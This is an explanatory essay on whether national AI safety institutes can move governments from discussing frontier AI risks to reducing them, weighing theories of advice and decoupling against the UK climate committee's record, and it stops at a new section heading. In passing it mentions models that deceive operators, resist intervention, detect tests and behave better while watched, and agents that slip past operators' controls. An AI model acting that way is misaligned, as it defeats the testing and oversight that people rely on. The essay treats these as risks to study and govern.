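# Can a national AI safety body move a country from discussing frontier AI risks to reducing them?

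## National AI safety bodies and what counts as action

A national AI safety body is an organisation created or endorsed by a government to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and help reduce them. Most date from 2023 or later, and they are usually called AI safety institutes, or AISIs. Nearly all of them test AI models, publish research or bring experts together, but very few can issue binding orders. It is therefore unclear whether they change what ministries, regulators and AI companies do. In October 2025, Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, three analysts of Chinese AI policy, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the real test of China's new body would be whether it could help shift the Chinese system from speaking about frontier AI risks to reducing them. The same test applies to the American, British and European bodies.

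Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, those that can each do many kinds of task, such as writing code and answering questions about chemistry. The boundary moves whenever a company releases a stronger model, and people disagree about where it lies, as the British institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledges. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. The usual examples are a biological attack carried out with an AI system's help, an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Testers who worry about loss of control look for the ability to deceive human operators, self-replicate and adapt to attempts to intervene.

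The likelihood of these risks is still disputed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. A safety body is partly an attempt to get that data sooner.

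### From Bletchley Park to ten jurisdictions

Britain and the United States used the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to announce the first two AI safety institutes. The British hosts focused the summit on major frontier risks and invited China, despite considerable controversy. Britain, the United States, China, twenty-five other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had a head start on its institute because it already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, announced that April with £100 million in funding. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, of 2 November, described the institute as a permanent form of the taskforce.

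Japan followed in February 2024. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, counted seven jurisdictions with some version of an institute by that October, and Singer and colleagues count ten by the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. According to the comparative study that Iyer summarises, the British, American and Japanese institutes all concentrated on safety, sat inside government and recruited technical experts. The newer bodies fit that description less closely. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be difficult to control. The label "AI safety institute" therefore covers both bodies that work mainly on privacy, bias or abusive images and bodies that work on catastrophic risk.

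The bodies' names have changed too. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. SSTI reported that the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on a new role as industry's main contact in government. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

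### Four designs, and what each can demand

Britain set up a testing institute inside a government ministry, with its own researchers. It mainly tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, before public release where possible (pre-deployment testing). It cannot require developers to do anything. Its founding paper says that it is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not run pass/fail tests. Access to the models depended on a pledge that leading companies had made to the taskforce, and the government said only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

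The British institute does have money, computing power and access to secrets. The government promised it annual funding for the rest of the decade, subject to review, and priority use of public supercomputers. The government also argued that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. These resources give companies a reason to cooperate. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison of the early institutes, reports anecdotally that some AI companies said they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

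The US body is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary standards and voluntary agreements among the centre's tools. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for pre-deployment evaluations. Companies can decline to sign such agreements, and the government can change the centre's purpose. Officials had already renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives.

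The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) compares CAISI with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. CAISI cannot prescribe standards, and it has recently stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

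China chose a network of existing institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, links Tsinghua University, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. This meant the government did not have to choose among rival institutions, and Canada, France and India have similar networks. In October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a commentator's newsletter, also found no secretariat. Its members remain independent, so it seems to have little authority over them, let alone over AI companies. It can represent China abroad and advise the government. Several members test models, but they do this as their own work and not for the association.

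The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which includes rules for advanced models. Among the institutes that the Centre for Future Generations compared in 2024, the AI Office was the only one with regulatory powers. It can require developers to meet their obligations under the Act, but can only ask them to do anything beyond that.

More power may not make a safety body better. The Centre for Future Generations suspected that an office that enforces rules would find it harder to win companies' trust, and companies that don't trust a tester may show it less. A body without powers needs good relations with companies to see their models at all, and Iyer reports a fear that this closeness will make the institutes lose their impartiality. Which kind of body works better depends a lot on whether the one with powers uses them.

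### Five levels of action

An institute might test a new model and warn that it could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. What happens next can vary widely, and sorting the possible outcomes into five levels makes them easier to compare.

| Level | What has happened | In the pathogen case |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An institution describes a risk or says that somebody should act | A minister repeats the warning in a speech |
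| Commitment | A named actor says that it will do a particular thing | The developer promises to test its next model for this ability before release |
| Rule or procedure | A defined task has an owner, with the staff and money to carry it out | A regulator requires the test and employs people to check it |
| Changed conduct | A ministry, regulator or developer does something differently | The developer holds the model back until its safeguards work |
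| Reduced risk | Harm becomes less likely or less severe | An amateur who tries gets no useful help from the model |

These don't have to happen in order. A developer can delay a model even if no rule requires it, and a ministry can run a well-funded procedure that changes nobody's behaviour. There is also less direct evidence towards the bottom of the table. Speeches are public, but nobody can count the attacks that didn't take place, so claims about reduced risk nearly always rest on indirect evidence.

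Signed pledges are harder to classify as discussion or action than they look. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out, it describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the audit reports. It has no legal force, no penalties and no supervising agency. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator of binding agreements for the US government's committee on foreign investment. It points out that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place, so a company that doesn't can't be found in breach. The word "will" appears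 only where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

On this scale, the four layers are a statement and the meetings are a weak commitment. The standards have no deadline, so a company can delay them indefinitely without breaking its word. The National Law Review commentary is more hopeful and considers it significant that such large companies endorsed independent audits. That is reasonable, and if a company hired an auditor, gave it access and paid for the work, the accord would have led to a procedure. A more specific pledge at least lets outsiders establish whether companies have kept it. AI Frontiers, for example, was able to report that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them.

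A published test result that changes no release counts as a statement if the institute has described a risk and everyone else has carried on as before. If a model passes and the company releases it on schedule, however, the test may have done its job. The test was part of a working check if the developer had a procedure for delaying the model after a bad result, but not if it would have released the model regardless. A good result is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

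A rule that nobody enforces doesn't meet the definition in the table, which requires an owner and resources. Even an owner named in law may lack key staff. The Centre for Future Generations noted that the EU's AI Office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist more than a hundred days after its launch in 2024. Enforcement of the rules on advanced models had not yet begun, so the vacancies show only a slow start. An unenforced rule can still change conduct if companies expect enforcement later, and in that case the changed conduct counts as action, not the rule itself. Secrecy also makes action hard to verify. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), did not release it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it contains a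 real procedure with people in charge of it.

The hardest case to judge is a safeguard that a company would have added anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies changed their conduct, but a national safety body may not deserve credit, since companies run their own tests and have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. The five levels record what happened, and finding the cause requires comparing that with what would have happened without the body. An extra safeguard also does not guarantee lower risk. In 2023 the British government judged that existing safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems, and new ones may not do better.

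### Why an institute's own activity does not count

A safety body can publish more reports, hire more staff and hold more meetings every year without changing how any ministry or company behaves. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports the American centre's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. The centre also lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of its agreements. The number of evaluations is a measure of the centre's activity, but judging whether that activity mattered would require a count of the products that companies changed because of its findings.

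In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan credit Britain's institute with more than 30 technical researchers, a free software library for testing models and plans for an office in Silicon Valley. They add that the long-term effect of this work on AI governance still needs assessment. They suggest judging an institute's success partly by how others behave, such as whether governments use its findings in policy and whether companies build models differently.

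Setting up an institute is itself an act of government, which complicates what counts as action. When Britain gave a team £100 million to study AI risks, it created a procedure with someone responsible for it and money to carry it out. But it left reducing those risks mostly to others, so the remaining question is whether they acted.

It can be hard to say when an output turns into action. In October 2026 CAISSI and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, slip past their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work and notifying the government. The published document becomes a company's procedure when the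 company adopts the steps and puts someone in charge of them. Something similar has already happened with Inspect, the British software library, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory used in 2025 to evaluate Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks. This is a small change, and it affects how a laboratory tests models rather than which models anyone releases, but it took place outside the institute that wrote the software.

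## Theories of how advice changes decisions, and why it often does not

The Shanghai AI Laboratory chose to use Britain's testing software, though nobody ordered it to. A safety body without powers always depends on others choosing to use what it produces. Researchers have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly in social policy, environmental policy and business, and their theories lead to quite different expectations of an AI safety institute.

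An industry ministry might endorse a new safety institute in the spring, with its minister warning in a speech that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. In the autumn, the same ministry might publish a plan to get hospitals, banks and factories to adopt AI as fast as possible. These positions can be consistent. Most uses of AI in a hospital have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control, so a ministry could sensibly promote ordinary tools while asking for stricter checks on the most capable models. It is harder to tell whether the plan would have been different without the institute.

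### Three ways to use advice

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, want researchers to pay more attention to the indirect ways in which evidence changes how people think. They criticise the heavy emphasis on a common picture of advice, in which an official has a question, looks for evidence, judges how good it is and applies it to a decision.

Much of this criticism goes back to the American scholar Carol Weiss. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven things people can mean when they say that policymakers use research. Later writers usually reduce these to three. Instrumental use means that the advice determines a decision. Conceptual use means that it changes how officials understand a problem, even if no decision follows. Symbolic use means that officials cite the advice to justify something they had already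 chosen, or point to research in progress as a reason not to act yet.

The ministry's autumn plan could show any of these uses. The use would be instrumental if the institute found that one model gives amateurs useful help with pathogens, and the ministry then dropped that model from its list of recommended products. It would be conceptual if officials who used to think of AI only as a source of growth added a system for reporting accidents, although the institute never asked for one. It would be symbolic if the ministry had finished the plan before the institute tested anything, and the minister mentioned the institute in the foreword only to reassure readers.

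Conceptual use is probably more common than instrumental use. Weiss observed in a 1977 article that officials use research mainly to orient themselves to problems and less to find solutions. If so, counting the decisions that cite an institute's reports will understate its influence.

Conceptual influence is also easy to claim. Any institute can say that it has changed how officials think, and no single decision could prove it wrong. The claim can be tested only if the change left some trace, such as internal papers that begin to discuss a new risk. Even then, the timing matters. If officials began discussing the risk after a newspaper story but before the institute's first briefing, the story is more likely to have prompted them.

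### When officials turn to experts

Weiss's categories describe what officials do with advice, but they don't explain when it changes officials' minds. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that this happens mainly under uncertainty. He focused on what he called epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Economists as a whole don't form one, because they share a profession but not a set of purposes. A school such as the Keynesians might.

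Leaders normally have some idea which policies will help them keep power and which allies they need. But a new technical problem can leave them unable to tell who will win or lose, and their ministries' usual procedures may stop working. They then ask specialists, whose explanations can change both what leaders believe their interests to be and which option they pick. Haas expected experts to have even more influence where a government is about to regulate a subject for the first time and has few fixed views about it. The influence lasts if the experts then get posts in ministries, regulators and international organisations.

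Frontier AI fits much of this description. In the invented case, the ministry might endorse the institute because officials don't know whether frontier AI threatens the ministry's goals. The institute's staff explain that one serious accident could turn the public against AI in hospitals too, and officials conclude that fast deployment needs safety checks. The ministry still wants growth, but the advice has changed what officials think will serve it.

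Haas also allowed that leaders may use experts for political ends. Some scholars in his journal issue expected leaders to defer, after a shock, to anyone who could offer credible technical advice. Others expected leaders to defer only to advice that served their existing goals. Leaders can use experts' figures to justify waiting until the problem becomes somebody else's responsibility, and can blame the experts if a policy goes wrong. On this view, the minister endorses the institute because it gives the ministry a respectable reason to postpone a decision. But Haas stressed that experts called in for political reasons sometimes impose their own views and move policy towards goals the leaders never intended.

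Ministries also fall back on what they know. Haas cites Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing safety regulations for tankers to offshore rigs. An industry ministry that has spent decades promoting new technology may treat frontier AI as one more technology to promote, and never feel uncertain enough to seek advice.

The biggest difficulty for AI safety institutes is disagreement among experts. Haas reports that earlier studies of American science policy found that scientists had, at best, slight and passing influence. When the evidence was ambiguous and the experts were divided, politics tended to decide the outcome. Researchers still disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are, so those who worry about them may not yet be an epistemic community in Haas's sense. An institute will probably have more influence on questions that a demonstration can settle, such as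 whether an amateur can bypass a particular safeguard, than on how likely people are to lose control of future systems.

The evidence for the theory is fairly thin. According to Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013), most of the research after Haas looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A single case in which experts gave advice and policy changed can't show that the policy would have stayed the same without it. Haas and his contributors did try to compare countries where experts were active with countries where they weren't, which is a better test.

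### Waiting for the right moment

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, put more weight on timing. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that flow more or less separately. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals for years whether or not anybody has asked for them, and elections and changes in the public mood alter what politicians will support. Now and then the streams meet, perhaps after a disaster or a change of government, and a window opens, usually briefly, in which a proposal can become policy.

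Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in getting an idea adopted, play an important role. They prepare a proposal in advance and attach it to whatever problem has just caught the government's attention. Some of China's leading AI thinkers seem to have done this in creating their country's association. Haas distinguished his expert communities from policy entrepreneurs by their shared principles, and from interest groups by their readiness to leave a debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs. In practice, the same person may act as both an expert of this kind and a policy entrepreneur.

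*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) cites Kingdon for the point that information can fail to influence action because it comes too early or too late in the life of an issue. Suppose the invented institute has spent a year drafting a rule that hospitals must be able to shut down any AI system within minutes. The ministry leaves it out of the autumn plan, and anyone judging the institute that winter would call the work wasted. In the spring an AI agent scrambles a hospital's records, journalists demand a response, and the ministry copies the draft into its guidance within a week.

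Waiting for the right moment can also excuse almost any failure, since an institute's supporters can always say that its policy window hasn't opened yet. An institute's influence is easier to judge when a window has clearly opened, such as in the weeks after a serious AI incident. If the government acts then but ignores the institute's proposals in favour of somebody else's, bad timing is no longer a good explanation.

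### What makes advice usable

Even well-timed advice fails if the people who receive it don't trust it or can't use it. Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, found that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when people see it as credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Credible information meets scientific standards. Relevant information, which they call salient, bears on a choice that somebody faces. Legitimate information comes from a process that people regard as fair to their concerns and values. Different audiences judge these qualities differently, so a report that satisfies researchers in a laboratory may not satisfy members of a parliament.

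Cash and colleagues argue in their working paper that each quality has a minimum level, and that falling short on any one quality can make the others useless. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, went largely unread by the governments that had signed the biodiversity treaty because it answered questions that interested them little. The early climate panel ran into a different problem when participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists.

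Raising one quality can lower another, which makes the balance hard to strike:

- If ministers and companies help choose an institute's tests, the results will probably be more relevant to their decisions. Outsiders may then suspect that politics or business shaped the science.
- Testers who keep their distance from government protect their credibility, but they may spend a year on a question that no official needs answered.
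- Consulting many groups can make the process fairer. It can also change the subject so much that the original audience loses interest.

In a single meeting, people with local knowledge can sometimes correct the experts' mistakes, suggest better questions and make the process fairer. Cash and colleagues describe how this worked in southwest Nebraska, where farmers were pumping too much water from a huge underground reservoir. A local water district and a county adviser brought together farmers, university researchers and the US Geological Survey to model the reservoir. Farmers and water managers supplied the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. The federal scientists did the complex modelling and put it through peer review. The district's manager and the county adviser translated between the groups, and each answered to more than one group.

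By the late 1990s, several water districts in parts of Texas had realised that they needed to regulate pumping, but they had no close ties to the scientists. They lacked the information to convince local people that rules were worthwhile or to decide which rules would be effective. In Nebraska, the model went to a district that could set regulations itself. Similarly, an AI safety institute that produces excellent tests may still need a ministry or regulator that can act on them.

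The industry ministry might ignore the institute's research even if it believes all of it. The autumn plan is about scheduling software, and a report on pathogens, though credible to biologists, doesn't help a hospital manager choose that software. Someone would need to turn the institute's findings into questions that hospital managers can ask their suppliers. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, which applies the same three criteria to medical advice, also examines this intermediary work, in which the organisation's staff help scientists reach agreement and help decision makers consider the result. An institute with no staff of its own would find that hard to do.

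This account has two weaknesses. First, Cash and colleagues say that each quality has a minimum level but not what that level is, so after any failure someone can say that one of the qualities was too low. Second, the people in Nebraska wanted an answer, but a ministry that has already chosen rapid deployment might not. It could find an institute's warning credible, relevant and fair and still reject it because acting on it would mean giving up too much. More communication wouldn't help in that case.

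### Why talk can replace action

Sociologists have a less hopeful explanation of why governments set up expert bodies. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations kept adding offices, programmes and procedures when research had repeatedly found that their daily work didn't follow the official blueprint. They argued that these structures bring legitimacy. Over time, people come to regard certain arrangements as things any responsible organisation has, and an organisation that adopts them gains support and resources whether or not the arrangements work.

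Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking the results, though the beliefs may be true. Conforming to a myth can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep their official structure separate from the work. The result is decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organisation declares and what it does. Organisations avoid close inspection, which would expose this gap, and rely on confidence and good faith.

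Organisations felt growing pressure to set up research departments once research and development had become a recognised profession. AI safety institutes could be spreading in the same way. They multiplied quickly after the Bletchley summit, and some of the later ones paid little attention to catastrophic risk. But they would also have spread quickly if many governments had learned about a real danger at the same time. The institutes' work is better evidence of governments' motives than how quickly the institutes appeared. A government that mainly wants legitimacy has no reason to give its institute a precise task or to check whether anybody uses its findings.

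In the invented ministry, this kind of decoupling could happen without anyone lying. The minister endorses an institute because modern governments have one. The safety team attends its workshops, the deployment team writes the autumn plan, and the two teams hardly meet. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) reports similar decoupling in business. It draws on 359 interviews across 17 multinational companies and concludes that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. A joint committee might help if the gap exists because two teams never talk, but it would do little if the minister wants the gap.

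Meyer and Rowan had described declarations and daily work as loosely connected. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, argued in his 1989 book *The Organization of Hypocrisy* that talk, decisions and action can also compensate for one another, so that strong words in one direction make it easier to act in the opposite direction. Organisations face groups with incompatible demands and can't satisfy them all by acting, but they can give one group a speech, another a formal decision and a third the action it wants. Brunsson didn't think this was simply a vice, because an organisation that had to act consistently on every demand might not survive.

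In Brunsson's theory, the ministry's safety speech and the institute satisfy worried scientists and voters, while its plan for fast deployment satisfies technology companies. Without the institute, the ministry might have had to slow deployment to calm its critics. A safety body could then be worse than none, because it removes pressure that would otherwise have led to action.

This serious charge needs different evidence from an accusation of window dressing. The autumn plan would have been much the same without the institute if Meyer and Rowan are right about the ministry, but bolder because of it if Brunsson is right. Evidence for Brunsson's view would be that legislators and journalists applied less pressure after the endorsement, and that officials then dropped safety measures they had been preparing. A speech and a contradictory policy in the same year would not be enough to show this.

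### Keeping promises without reducing risk

A government can also do everything it promised without making anyone safer. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy has little or no clear connection to the goal. Bromley and Powell argued that most people think only of policy–practice decoupling, while means–ends decoupling has become more common and does more damage. Funders, auditors and the public increasingly demand proof that organisations do what they say, and the easiest way to provide it is to carry out visible procedures.

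They expected three main consequences when it is hard to see whether an activity works. Organisations would monitor it anyway and their internal structures would grow more complicated, they would keep reforming themselves, and they would often divert money and attention from their main purpose to this monitoring and reform.

A study of charities shows how both forms arise from the same practice. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked whether they produced a strategic plan. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first. The documents they called strategic plans varied widely, and so did their reasons for planning. Funders required some of the plans, and others began with a board member's suggestion or a training course. Some charities lacked the will or the skills to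 put their plans into practice. Others made planning a routine but struggled to fit it to their priorities. We can therefore infer little about a charity's work from the fact that it has a strategic plan, just as we can infer little about an organisation's work from the name "AI safety institute".

On the five levels of action, an organisation with policy–practice decoupling does not get as far as changing its conduct, while one with means–ends decoupling changes its conduct without reducing the risk. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a theoretical article on voluntary sustainability standards, expects means–ends decoupling especially in fields where practices, causes and results are hard to follow. AI safety is such a field, because the disasters in question are rare or have never happened, and because a model that detects a test may behave better during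 it than afterwards.

The industry ministry might respond to criticism of its plan by requiring every hospital to file an AI safety assessment. The institute trains the assessors, the hospitals file on time, and the ministry reports full compliance. Hospital care may well improve. But if the institute was originally worried that a criminal could use a frontier model to make a pathogen, the ministry has kept its word and changed how hospitals behave without reducing that catastrophic risk, because the criminal doesn't need a hospital's software.

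Legal powers alone would not solve this. A regulator can close the gap between policy and practice by punishing anyone who skips a test, but if the test measures the wrong thing, enforcement will only make people perform it more carefully. But an uncertain connection between a test and safety doesn't prove that there is none, because a good safeguard and a useless one can look alike for years where results are hard to see.

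### How declarations can bind later

Public declarations may have more effect than sceptics expect, because they give critics a standard to hold the government to, even if the government didn't mean them. Once a minister has called frontier AI a possible catastrophe, an opposition politician can ask why the ministry spends a hundred times more on promoting AI than on testing it. The minister can no longer reply that the risk is science fiction. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment, because the speaker has to act or suffer for looking dishonest.

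A declaration can give critics a standard to hold their government to for years, but they may be punished severely for using it. The Helsinki Final Act is a well-known example. The Soviet Union and thirty-four other states signed it in 1975, and although it wasn't legally binding, it included a promise to respect human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record how their government broke that promise, and Western governments took up their cause at later meetings. The Soviet authorities imprisoned many of the group's members, and the group dissolved itself in 1982. Historians still disagree about how much the agreement contributed to the changes of the late 1980s.

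The theorists of decoupling partly allow for this. Meyer and Rowan observed that courts' ideas of negligence and prudence are among the forces that hold organisations to accepted arrangements. If enough governments and companies say that responsible developers test their models before release, a court might one day judge a developer careless for not doing so. The demands for accountability that Bromley and Powell describe also make it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out. And some of the people an institute hires will take its official purpose seriously, whatever the minister intended, much as Haas's experts did when leaders called them in for political reasons.

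A declaration is more useful to critics when it names actions to take, as the Seoul commitments did, than when it is vague, like the White House accord. The audience also matters, because a minister who needs votes from people worried about AI has more to lose than one whose supporters want faster growth. Critics need enough information and freedom to compare the government's words with its actions in public. A new government can also rename an institute and drop its predecessor's warnings with little political risk, since its own supporters may never have liked them.

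Brunsson's theory and rhetorical entrapment predict opposite reactions from the critics. If the endorsement works as compensation, they should go quiet. If it works as a trap, they should quote it increasingly often, and the ministry should eventually concede something it had resisted. Both could happen in turn at the same ministry, so a judgement made six months after the speech may be wrong five years later. That possibility doesn't justify crediting every speech with future effects, because a declaration remains only a statement until somebody uses it successfully.

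### Conditions that should make a difference

Although these theorists disagree about governments' motives, their work suggests five conditions under which a body without powers is more likely to change conduct. Haas's work most directly supports the first two: access to decision makers and an institutional base of posts and resources. The third, independence, rests mainly on the work on credibility and legitimacy. The last two, an enforcing partner and a duty on ministries to respond, are inferences from the theories of decoupling and rhetorical entrapment, and they need testing more than the others.

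The conditions can conflict. An institute inside a ministry has better access than one outside, but it is easier for the minister to control. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a government that already takes frontier risks seriously will give its institute more money and listen to it more. Well-funded institutes may therefore look effective even if the funding makes no difference. The observations in the last column are the strongest evidence when they come from countries or periods that were otherwise alike.

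| Condition | Theory behind it | Why it should help | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to decision makers | Expert communities; policy windows | Experts can explain a risk while officials are still unsure, and have a proposal ready when a window opens | Ministries that meet the institute regularly change their plans no more often than ministries that only read its reports |
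| Own resources | Expert communities; usable advice | Staff can run tests, translate the findings and stay in contact after the launch | Bodies without staff or a budget change conduct as often as well-funded ones |
| Independence | Credibility and legitimacy | People who dislike a finding can't easily dismiss it as politics or business | Sceptics accept findings just as readily when ministers or developers control the tests |
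| An enforcing partner | Policy–practice decoupling | Somebody can act on a finding and check that practice follows policy | Developers respond to findings equally well where no regulator can act on them |
| A duty to respond | Symbolic use; rhetorical entrapment | Ministers must accept or reject advice in public, which gives critics a specific answer to quote | Ministries that must reply act on advice no more often than ministries that may ignore it |

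## What older advisory and safety bodies changed

AI safety institutes are too young to show how often governments will act on their advice. Bodies that can advise but not give orders have existed for much longer in climate policy, transport, public finance and biology, and one such office served the US Congress until 1995. Each had some of the conditions that should help a body without powers, such as its own resources or a partner that could enforce its advice, but lacked others.

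### Britain's climate advisers

The Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee (CCC), a group of experts that advises the British government on how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. On its advice, Parliament sets five-year legal limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets. The committee cannot change policy itself, but it reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government is legally required to reply.

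Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018 to find out who used its advice. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* reports that all the major parties used the committee's analysis, often to hold the government to account or to argue for more ambitious policy. The study found little evidence that they used it merely symbolically. The committee mostly supplied information that all sides trusted.

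*The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018), an earlier report by the same researchers, counted 856 mentions of the committee in just under ten years. Labour, in opposition for most of that time, made about 60% of those in the House of Commons, while Conservative members cited the committee only about half as often as their number of seats would suggest. No prime minister had mentioned it. It looks as if critics were using an official standard against the government, although Labour may simply have cared more about climate change.

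Mentions are a weak measure of influence. The committee's chairman, who sat in the House of Lords, made nearly 6% of them, and parliamentary records don't cover what officials do inside a ministry. The three researchers also disclose that one of them had been a member of the committee.

The government's decisions were more mixed. Parliament adopted the headline level that the committee recommended for each of the first five carbon budgets, but did not follow some of the accompanying advice. In 2016, for example, it declined to count emissions from international shipping. The government has since proposed legislation to count them from 2033.

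Advice on how to meet the targets did much worse. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) classified the government's written replies to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23% of them, and hardly any in full. *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025) is a briefing on the same research from CAST, a British centre for climate and social research. It reports that the government rejected 47% of the 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and gave non-committal answers to another 31%, typically promising to "explore" or "consult on" an idea.

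The committee had far more success with distant targets than with the measures needed to reach them. A 2030 target causes a minister in 2016 very little trouble, whereas a rule on home heating annoys builders and householders straight away. Recommendations on emissions were also less likely to be accepted if they contained a number or a deadline. Any adviser therefore faces an awkward choice, because making a recommendation vague helps it get accepted but also makes it easier for a government to accept it and do nothing.

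Persistence seems to help. Recommendations on preparing for a hotter climate were nearly five times more likely to be accepted if they repeated an earlier one. Dudley (2023), in *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*, traces one such repeated recommendation. In 2011 the committee first called for a policy to stop buildings overheating. It repeated the advice at least ten times across six reports up to 2020, eventually addressing seven government departments and the national health regulator. England brought in a rule on overheating in new homes in 2022. Repetition may have overcome resistance, but the committee may also have kept repeating the advice that officials were slowly coming to accept.

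Dudley also interviewed 36 people, including committee staff and government officials. She concluded that the wording of a recommendation mattered less than conditions outside the committee's control, particularly the government's priorities, its existing policies and support from interested groups. Extreme weather sometimes led officials to use a recommendation directly. In calmer periods, the committee's ideas spread slowly through the government and changed how people thought.

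The most recent record looks better, although it measures something different. In the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), its members assessed what had happened to the 43 priority recommendations they made to the British government the year before:

| Committee's verdict | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Good progress | 8 |
| Moderate progress | 13 |
| Some but insufficient progress | 17 |
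| No progress | 4 |
| Too early to assess | 1 |

Almost half therefore saw good or moderate progress. Dudley counted written acceptance, whereas the committee now scores delivery, so the two figures don't show that the government has become twice as willing to listen since her period. Scoring also requires judgement. For example, the committee had asked for rules to keep new homes off the gas grid from 2026. It gave the government "moderate progress" for regulations that start in March 2027 in England and Wales and allow another year of transition.

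The scores also don't show that the advice caused the progress. Both recommendations on expanding low-carbon electricity scored "good progress", but clean electricity was already one of the government's main goals. The government made no progress on a programme to take public buildings off fossil fuels, and was closing the existing scheme. British emissions have halved since 1990, but they began falling well before the committee existed.

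Unlike most advisers, the committee is helped by the threat of legal action, because campaigners can take the government to court if it breaches its duties under the Act. The High Court ruled against the government's climate plans in 2022 and again in 2024, and ministers published a new plan in October 2025. The judges enforced the law, not the committee's recommendations, but their rulings gave ministers a reason to take the committee's criticism of weak plans seriously.

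### America's accident investigators

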